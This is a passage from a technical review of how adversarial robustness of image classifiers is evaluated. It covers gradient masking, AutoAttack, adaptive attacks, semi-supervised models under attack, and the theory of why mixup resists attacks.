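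Even TRADES, which penalises the worst change in prediction that an attack can find, is not immune, because a network can lower the penalty either by becoming smoother or by making that attack fail. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds came out like this:

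| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack (no gradients) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD than the other network, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is only half that of the other. In some epochs of unstable training, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones.

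Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a smoothness penalty weight of β = 3, seven of ten runs were unstable with batches of 256 images and none were with batches of 512. Every run was unstable with β = 1, and at most one in ten was with β = 6, so a weak penalty caused more masking than a strong one. Masking was less likely on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, but the earlier CIFAR-10 figure for TRADES with β = 1 also comes from 10-step PGD and needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

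### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, each a result that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes them in a longer checklist for evaluating defences.

An iterative attack such as PGD should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack such as FGSM, because it can reach every point that FGSM can and can also change direction between steps. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

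White-box attacks should beat transfer and query attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can also run any attack that doesn't need them. Carlini and colleagues add that a gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where a gradient-based attack fails.

An attack's success rate should rise with ε, since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. With no limit, it should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Even ε = 128/255 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier assigns that grey image a single class, which is correct for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

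Finally, random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. A random perturbation typically has to be many times larger than the smallest adversarial one to change the classifier's prediction, so if random search succeeds where PGD failed, PGD was working very badly.

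The ballot networks show several of these signs. Mahmood and colleagues attacked 1,000 images of clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles that the networks classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy of one architecture, ResNet-20, trained once on clear bubbles only and once with ambiguous marks added. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training set | Attack and loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
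|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | FGSM, cross-entropy | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles | PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | APGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | APGD, margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With ambiguous marks | FGSM, cross-entropy | 72.1% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| With ambiguous marks | PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
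| With ambiguous marks | APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | APGD, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker choose any image, yet PGD failed on every image for the first network and on a sixth of them for the second. A single-step attack did better than a multi-step one on the first network, and APGD did worse on the second as its budget grew. Attacking the margin between the two scores, which bypasses the softmax, removed these failures on both networks.

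None of these networks had any defence. Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report masking in undefended classifiers, and they attribute it to numerical instability in the softmax calculation. The finding is relevant to semi-supervised models, which are also undefended in most studies and often learn to make very confident predictions.

### Why passing every test is not proof

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and they expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass it. Most of the tests compare one attack with another, so they do not reveal a problem when all the attacks fail. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM and PGD starting from the original image both fail, so their success rates are equal.

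Random components in a model interfere with gradient-based attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-free attacks also fail most often on such models, so the white-box attack may still succeed more often. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They object that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not catch every case of masking.

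Papers still offer such checks as evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows that its networks' robust accuracy falls as the number of PGD steps rises from 1 to 200 and as ε grows from 2/255 to 64/255. Curves like these rule out the crude failures of the ballot networks, but a network with a subtler failure could produce them too.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. The researcher modifies the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples within the budget, then runs the same attack that the evaluation used. If the attack cannot find these examples, its failure on the original model is weak evidence that the model is robust. This test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

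### Setting the budget and running PGD

A sound evaluation first fixes the norm, ε and the pixel scale, and keeps them the same for every model. Many networks begin by subtracting a mean from the pixel values and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the original scale becomes about 0.125 on the new one. A researcher who applies 8/255 to the rescaled values therefore gives the attacker only a quarter of the intended budget. Carlini and colleagues add that the attack must have access to the whole model, including any preprocessing, and that papers should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy.

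The evaluation should next run PGD with more than one loss. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the best fixed step size, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the estimate of average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 50.4%. The step size also affects the result, so the evaluation should try several.

The attack needs enough steps to converge and several random restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) reports both checks for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, while running the 40-step attack with ten restarts lowered it to 51.86%. Restarts also help more than extra steps in the one-dimensional example, where PGD could alternate between 4 and 6 for a million steps.

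Li and colleagues measure convergence directly with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC(xₖ) = max_{δ ∈ S} (x + δ − xₖ) · ∇L(xₖ)

Here x is the original image, xₖ is the attacked image after k steps and S is the set of allowed perturbations. FOSC measures how much further the loss could rise within S, as predicted by the current gradient, so it is near zero once the attack has reached a maximum. In the unstable TRADES run, it rose sharply when masking set in. FOSC cannot detect saturation, because it is also zero when the gradient is zero, which makes an attack that never moved look fully converged.

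An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every loss, step size and restart tried. If two attacks each break 50 of 100 images, and 40 images are in both sets, the attacks break 60 images in total. Robust accuracy is then at most 40%, although either attack alone would give 50%.

### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each new model. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

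The first attack, APGD with the cross-entropy loss, runs for 100 steps and starts with a step size of 2ε, which lets it cross the whole allowed perturbation range in one step. At set points during the run, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

The second attack is APGD with a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z_y be the score of the true class, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the highest and third-highest scores. The basic form is

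DLR = −(z_y − max_{i ≠ y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the three highest scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the true class is first, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, while cross-entropy would saturate. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator for their two-class ballots.

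The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, rather than the highest loss within the budget. It uses gradients of the class scores, so it still works when the softmax is saturated. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 results. Each row is labelled with the defence's first author, except the row for Mądry's adversarial training. Xiao's defence is k-Winners-Take-All, and Atzmon's is the model from the rescaling experiment.

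| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
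| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

For the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point. On the other models, at least one attack fails badly. Using only the cross-entropy loss would have left Pang's model with 89.5% accuracy under attack, although the other losses break it completely.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. On Xiao's model, Square Attack was more effective than every gradient-based attack, a classic sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks.

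The RobustBench leaderboard excludes the kinds of model for which AutoAttack is least reliable. An eligible model must have generally non-zero gradients with respect to its input, make predictions without randomness, and classify images without running an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. A new entry also needs a public paper, and its creators must share the trained model to get a verified score. RobustBench accepts results from other attacks and lists them whenever they lower an entry's robust accuracy.

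Recent papers sometimes depart from the standard version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's, which matters when methods differ by a point or less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD for its main results because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. But a weaker attack can produce differences that do not appear under a stronger one. In two of the paper's training set-ups, robustness improved under the weaker attacks but stayed the same under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

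### Attacks written for one defence

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. The next step is an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes two techniques that such attacks often use.

Attackers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when one step of the model has no useful derivative. They run the real model forwards but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, so that its output is close to its input, they can skip it in the gradient computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that computed gradients through the defence itself, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and under attacks without gradients.

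If the model is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step. The same issue arises with newer defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a tool for automated testing, cites work showing that single random trials and faulty gradients had inflated the measured robustness of these defences.

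An adaptive attack does not guarantee a good evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Many of those tests reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues mostly succeeded with simpler attacks that stayed close to plain gradient descent, and focused on choosing a good loss. Such a loss is easy to optimise and rises only when the attack comes closer to success. With a poorly chosen loss, an attack can find the exact maximum and still not change the prediction.

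Attacks need little adaptation for most semi-supervised classifiers, because the unlabelled images affect only the weights and the trained model is an ordinary network. The attacker should still check for saturated outputs and, if necessary, attack the class scores directly. Mean Teacher keeps two copies of the network, so the attack has to target the copy that makes the predictions.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) later automated part of the process. Their program, described in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, searches through combinations of known attack components. On 24 defences it was about as strong as AutoAttack or stronger, and for ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples.

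Language models can now write attacks too. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent, given a defence's paper and code, can produce images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 cleaned-up versions from a self-study course. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. In the published version of the paper, the newer Claude Opus 4 reached 30% on the real code. Much stronger models have appeared since, so today's agents can probably break more. An agent's failure is still weak evidence that a defence works, because the code may simply have been hard to work with.

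### Certifying where possible

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound. A certificate may come from a Lipschitz constant and a margin, from a program that checks the network's output for every perturbation within the budget, or from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends certificates wherever the model allows them, but notes that a proof covers only the images tested and does not extend to new ones.

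The robust accuracy estimated by attacks can come close to the certified lower bound. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network that others had trained to be easy to certify, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 95.3%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. The network's robust accuracy on the test set is provably at least 93.32%, so no attack within that budget can lower the estimate by more than 0.64 percentage points. The gap is usually much wider for CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and most claims about their robustness rely on attacks alone.

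## Are ordinary semi-supervised models harder to attack than supervised ones?

Ordinary training, whether supervised or semi-supervised, uses no adversarial examples. A good attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 reduces the accuracy of ordinary supervised networks to about 0%, and ordinary semi-supervised networks have also scored about 0%. The two could still differ at smaller budgets, where both classify some attacked images correctly, but measuring that difference takes a careful comparison.

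### What a fair comparison needs

A semi-supervised model needs two supervised baselines: one trained only on the same labelled images, to measure the effect of adding unlabelled images, and one trained on the whole dataset with every label, to measure the effect of the missing labels. If a study has only the second baseline, low robustness could come from either the semi-supervised method or the shortage of labels.

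All three models should have the same architecture and the same augmentation, meaning the random crops, flips and distortions applied to images during training. FixMatch includes heavy distortions, while supervised training often uses only flips and small shifts. Augmentation can have a larger effect than the unlabelled images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), half a million unlabelled images raised a network's clean accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4%, while the paper cites 97.4% for the same network with strong augmentation and no unlabelled images. If FixMatch were more robust than a supervised network with plain augmentation, the distortions alone might explain the difference.

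Including test images in the unlabelled set could inflate robust accuracy, because training can make the model smooth around an image even without its label. Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from, so they first removed every image within ℓ2 distance 7.8 of a CIFAR-10 test image, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. This excluded about 13.5 million of the 79.3 million candidates.

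Each method also needs several runs, with different random seeds and different choices of labelled images. With only 25 labels per class, a few unusual labelled images can change the result. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 1.6 with 1,000.

A study should report the attack success rate beside robust accuracy, but comparing success rates can also mislead, because each model's rate is calculated only over the images it classifies correctly. Suppose a supervised model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack changes 320 of those answers. A semi-supervised model has the same results on those 800 images but also classifies 100 harder images correctly, and the attack changes 80 of those answers. The attack success rate is then 44% for the semi-supervised model and 40% for the supervised one, although both are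 equally robust on the 800 images they share.

| | Supervised | Semi-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 800 | 900 |
| Still correct under attack | 480 | 500 |
| Robust accuracy | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Attack success rate, all correct images | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| Attack success rate, images both get right | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The two measures again rank the models in opposite orders, although the models are equally robust on the images that both classify correctly. The extra images that the semi-supervised model learned to classify are probably close to its decision boundary, so attacks succeed on them more often. Comparing the models only on the shared images removes this effect.

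Finally, the comparison should cover a range of perturbation budgets, because a single large budget can hide differences between models. If an attacker typically has to change each pixel value by 0.5/255 to fool one model and by 1.5/255 to fool another, the second is three times harder to attack, but both would still have close to 0% accuracy at 8/255.

### Self-training with 500,000 extra images

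Carmon and colleagues ran the clearest test of ordinary self-training. They trained a large network, a Wide ResNet 28-10, on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to assign pseudo-labels to 500,000 images from the Tiny Images collection. They then trained another network of the same type on both sets.

Carmon and colleagues selected the unlabelled images by training a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else, and keeping the 50,000 images with the highest confidence scores for each CIFAR-10 class. Most of the selected images were relevant, but many of those classified as frogs or deer showed something else.

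The final network used the same settings as one of the noise-trained models, but without the noise. The noise-trained model's loss was the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between its predictions for an image and for a noisy copy. Without noise, the image and its copy are identical, so the penalty is zero and only the cross-entropy on the labels and pseudo-labels remains.

This network reached 96.4% clean accuracy. A 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, starting from the original image, reduced its accuracy to 0.3%, and a stronger version with 40 steps and five random restarts reduced it to 0%. Gradient masking cannot explain the 0%, since it only inflates robust accuracy.

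Carmon and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for the supervised network with 96.0% clean accuracy, but it cannot have been below 0%, so self-training gave no advantage at this budget. The same unlabelled images did improve robustness when Carmon and colleagues trained the final network against attacks, which suggests that the problem was the loss rather than the images.

They also tried ordinary self-training on SVHN, with 73,000 labelled images and 531,000 images whose labels they had removed. This raised clean accuracy from 96.6% to 97.1%, compared with 98.2% when they used the true labels for all the images. They did not report how these three networks performed under attack.

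These experiments test whether extra unlabelled images help a network that already has plenty of labels. They do not test learning from a few hundred labels. Their self-training has no consistency loss and never updates its pseudo-labels.

### A problem where ordinary self-training does work

The same paper proves that ordinary self-training can produce a robust classifier in a simpler problem, which Schmidt and colleagues had introduced earlier. Each input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

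x = yμ + noise

Here μ is a fixed list of numbers, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every position. Training involves no attack. The learner averages yx over the labelled examples to get a weight vector θ and predicts the sign of θ·x. For self-training, it uses these predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled examples, then averages yx over those examples with the pseudo-labels as y.

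As with any linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the robust accuracy is therefore

Φ( (μ·θ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖₂) )

Suppose there are 10 million inputs, every entry of μ is 1, σ = 100 and ε = 0.25. After ten labelled examples, each weight is 1 plus an error of typical size 32. The errors partly cancel when the classifier adds up its inputs, so clean accuracy is 84%. However, the attacker can exploit every error. The average absolute weight is about 25, so the attack shifts the score by 6.3 per input, while the true signal is 1 per input, and robust accuracy is practically zero.

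We now add 200,000 unlabelled examples. Their pseudo-labels are right 84% of the time, which reduces the signal in each weight to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, but averaging over so many examples reduces the typical error to 0.22. The attack can now shift the score by only 0.17 per input, against a signal of 0.68, so robust accuracy is almost 100%. The many extra inputs the classifier needed to become robust did not have to be labelled.

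This works because the most accurate classifier in this problem is also robust, so an ordinary learner is vulnerable only through errors that average out with more data. The same does not seem to be true of images. Prach and Lampert's experiments with filtered CIFAR-10 images showed that very faint patterns can predict the class well. These patterns are real features of the data, so an ordinary network may learn them better when it is given more images. The 0% score of the self-trained CIFAR-10 network fits this explanation.

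### FixMatch and FlexMatch without a defence

In *DAD++*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023) propose a defence that detects adversarial images at test time and filters out some of their fine detail. To measure its effect, they first attacked undefended networks trained with either FixMatch or FlexMatch, two modern semi-supervised methods. FlexMatch is a variant of FixMatch that adjusts the confidence threshold separately for each class.

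| Dataset | Training | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | ResNet-18 | 93.36% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 16-1 | 92.69% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FlexMatch | Wide ResNet 16-1 | 94.80% | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | FixMatch | Wide ResNet 16-1 | 94.52% | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| SVHN | FlexMatch | Wide ResNet 16-1 | 70.76% | 0.13% | 0% |

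The networks differ in architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method. Still, it shows that FixMatch and FlexMatch give no useful protection on either dataset, even though both methods include a consistency loss and FixMatch has high clean accuracy on both datasets.

A weak attack can also easily make one method look more robust than another, as it does on SVHN. Under PGD, FixMatch appears about seven times as robust as FlexMatch, but nearly all of that lead disappears under AutoAttack. On the full SVHN test set, 0.96% is about 250 images and 0.01% is about three.

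### Do fewer labels make a model more robust?

In the undated paper *Adversarial Attacks on Semi-Supervised Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Tu and colleagues report a more surprising result, that semi-supervised models resist strong attacks better when trained with fewer labels. They used between 250 and 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels to train Mean Teacher, MixMatch, FixMatch and SNTG, a method that makes a network give neighbouring images similar predictions. They then attacked the test images with FGSM. The FixMatch success rates in the table were calculated from their accuracies, assuming that the attack turned no wrong answers into right ones.

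| Labels | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | Attack success rate at ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 91.9% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 73.9% | 20% |
| 500 | 92.4% | 91.5% | 79.4% | 55.9% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 93.2% | 92.1% | 67.7% | 33.8% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 60.2% | 31.0% | 67% |

For all the methods, attacks succeed more often as the number of labels grows. Between 250 and 4,000 labels, the success rate at ε = 1.0 rises from 18% to 71% for Mean Teacher and from 20% to 68% for MixMatch. Differences in clean accuracy, which also rises with the number of labels, do not explain this increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that fewer labels may produce a less abrupt decision boundary, so that small changes to an image affect the prediction less.

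The paper does not state its pixel scale, which determines whether these numbers are meaningful. On a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 1.0 would push every pixel value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient, destroying the original picture. A model would be unlikely to classify 73.9% of the attacked images correctly unless most gradients had rounded to zero and the attack had failed.

The paper's multi-step attacks lead to the same conclusion. With 500 labels and ε = 0.3, FixMatch keeps 84.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, this budget is 76.5/255, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison was adversarially trained and reached only 75.3% at 8/255. An ordinary FixMatch network cannot plausibly do better against a far larger perturbation.

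The CIFAR-10 results make more sense if ε is measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. An ε of 1.0 would then be 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget, and an ε of 0.01 would be a hundredth of one step in pixel brightness. At ε = 0.01, FixMatch with 4,000 labels loses only 0.02 points of accuracy, or two of the 10,000 test images. PGD is only slightly stronger than FGSM at ε = 0.3, which is expected if the budget is so small that the loss is almost linear within it.

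However, the paper's MNIST experiment does not fit that scale. Wang and colleagues attacked a supervised MNIST network with the same settings, including ε = 0.3, and FGSM reduced its accuracy to 57.3%. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.3 is about a thousandth of the pixel range, which is far too small to cause such a loss on MNIST. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 is a common perturbation limit for MNIST. Either the paper used different pixel scales for the two datasets, or the attack worked on MNIST and largely failed on CIFAR-10.

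If the CIFAR-10 scale did run from 0 to 255, the models would be fragile, since a single step of 1/255 makes FixMatch with 4,000 labels misclassify two thirds of the images it had classified correctly. The smaller drop in accuracy with 250 labels could reflect a real difference at very small budgets or gradients that are less useful to the attack. The paper varies the number of labels only with FGSM and runs its stronger attacks only with 500 labels, so its results cannot separate these explanations. Running PGD with a margin loss at several budgets below 2/255, for every number of labels, would help to separate them.

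Other parts of the design also make the comparison unfair. Wang and colleagues trained no supervised network on CIFAR-10. They instead contrast their result with another group's finding that supervised models become more robust with more data, so differences in architecture, attack or budget could explain the contrast. They also trained each model until its accuracy on the test set was close to the published figure, then attacked those same test images.

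Oddly, Mean Teacher with 500 labels is more accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.3 (69.7%) than at ε = 0.1 (68.3%). One-step attacks can occasionally be less effective at a larger ε, but this result is another reason to repeat the experiment with several seeds and a stronger attack.

### Attacks built from public labels

Semi-supervised models might have a weakness of their own if their few labelled images come from a public dataset. *Exploring Public Data Vulnerabilities in Semi-Supervised Learning Models through Gray-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) studies transfer attacks in which the attacker trains a substitute network on those images.

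The attack works better when the two networks have similar gradients. If g is the substitute's gradient and h is the target's, an FGSM step built on the substitute raises the target's loss by approximately

ε Σ sign(gᵢ) hᵢ

If the entries of h all have the same size and the signs of the two gradients agree at 60% of the pixel values, the transferred step raises the loss 20% as much as a white-box step does. Random changes had less than 2% of the white-box effect in the earlier linear example, so even modest agreement makes transfer much more effective than random noise. The researchers compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and found that their gradients were more similar when both networks had trained on the same dataset.

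Their main classification experiment used CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels. The targets included networks trained with pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher, FixMatch and FlexMatch, and the substitute was a Wide ResNet 28-8. They built the adversarial examples with FGSM and multi-step attacks, including PGD with 10 and 100 steps at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply for the semi-supervised methods. In a separate test of pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the attacks reduced accuracy by 68% to 98%, depending on the dataset and attack.

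The attacker in these experiments may have had access to more than the labels. Semi-supervised pipelines often start from a public network that supplies the first pseudo-labels, and the researchers treat access to that network as a separate case. When the attacker had to use a private network with different settings or a different architecture, accuracy fell by only 6% to 35%. Sharing a network with the target therefore seems to matter a great deal, in addition to sharing its labelled images.

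The researchers describe the damage as similar to that of a white-box attack, but the only white-box attack they compare against is FGSM. Multi-step PGD on the target itself would be a stronger reference, and the transferred attack might look much weaker beside it. They also report using 10,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-100 images for training and the remaining 50,000 for testing, which leaves no separate images for the unlabelled set. This may just be loose wording, but if the unlabelled and test sets overlapped, the models were not tested on new images.

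The experiments show that an attacker can exploit public labels, but they do not show that semi-supervised models are more vulnerable than supervised ones. To test that, the researchers would need to send the same adversarial images to a supervised network trained on the same labels. That network might well be easier to fool, because it would have learned from the same images and in the same way as the attacker's substitute. A semi-supervised target has also learned from unlabelled images that the substitute never used.

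## Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images instead of the original images. It usually raises clean accuracy. MixMatch applies it to unlabelled images. Several papers report that mixup protects against attacks, but the protection is large only against FGSM and almost disappears against PGD.

### The loss, with real and guessed labels

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two random training images and their labels with the same weight λ:

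x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The weight λ follows a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and as α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training. The mixup loss is the average cross-entropy over all blended examples. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% horse, the cross-entropy is −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(horse), which is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to horse. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised the clean accuracy of a Wide ResNet 28-10 from 96.2% to 97.3%.

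Most blends lie far outside the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. If the largest difference between two CIFAR-10 images is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a blend is within 8/255 of one image only when the other has a weight below 4%. With α = 1, about 8% of blends meet this condition.

Unlabelled images need guessed labels before they can be blended. MixMatch sharpens its guesses by raising each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With T = 0.5, an average prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). MixMatch then blends every image in the batch with a random partner, giving the original image the larger weight. Berthelot and colleagues use cross-entropy as the loss for blends that started from labelled images, and the squared difference between the blended guess and the network's probabilities for those that started from unlabelled images.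 *ReMixMatch* (2019), a later version of the method, describes the rest as ordinary supervised training with minor changes.

Interpolation consistency training, which Vikas Verma and four co-authors proposed in 2019, blends unlabelled images with each other. It uses a student and a teacher network, as Mean Teacher does. If p gives the student's probabilities and p′ the teacher's, the loss on two unlabelled images u₁ and u₂ is

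‖ p(λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂) − [λp′(u₁) + (1 − λ)p′(u₂)] ‖₂²

Both methods therefore encourage linearity between training images, including images without labels.

### From mixup to a bound on adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* that the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a certain attack. They consider two classes, labelled y = 0 and y = 1, and a network that outputs a single score f(x) and assigns probability p to class 1.

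They begin by removing the blended labels. The loss is linear in the label, so training on a label that is 70% cat has the same average effect as using the label "cat" 70% of the time and the other label 30% of the time. Mixup is then the same as training with an unblended label on an image that has moved part of the way towards a random training image r:

xᵢ + (1 − λ)(r − xᵢ)

The distribution of λ shifts towards 1 because the image with the larger weight supplies the label more often. With α = 1, the average move is a third of the way to r.

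The next step is a second-order Taylor expansion around the original image:

mixup loss ≈ standard loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

If x̄ is the average training image, the logistic loss gives these three terms, each averaged over the training images and over r:

R₁ = E[1 − λ] · (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)

R₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [∇f(xᵢ)·(r − xᵢ)]²

R₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · (pᵢ − yᵢ) (r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ)

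R₁ and R₂ depend on the slope of the score in the direction of other training images, and R₃ depends on its curvature. Networks built from ReLU units and max-pooling are piecewise linear, so R₃ is zero for them.

The same expansion for an attack of ℓ2 length η gives

adversarial loss ≈ standard loss + η |pᵢ − yᵢ| ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂ + ½ η² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

This contains the full length of the gradient, while the mixup terms contain only its components towards other images. To connect the two, the proof assumes that the network classifies every training image correctly and that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The second assumption holds for logistic regression and for ReLU networks without bias terms. If the pixel values are centred so that x̄ = 0, R₁ becomes E[1 − λ] · |pᵢ − yᵢ| · |f(xᵢ)|. That equals the first adversarial term for an attack of length

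ηᵢ = E[1 − λ] · |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂

R₂ is at least as large as the second adversarial term at this length, so the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss. A network with a low mixup loss must therefore also have a low loss under this attack.

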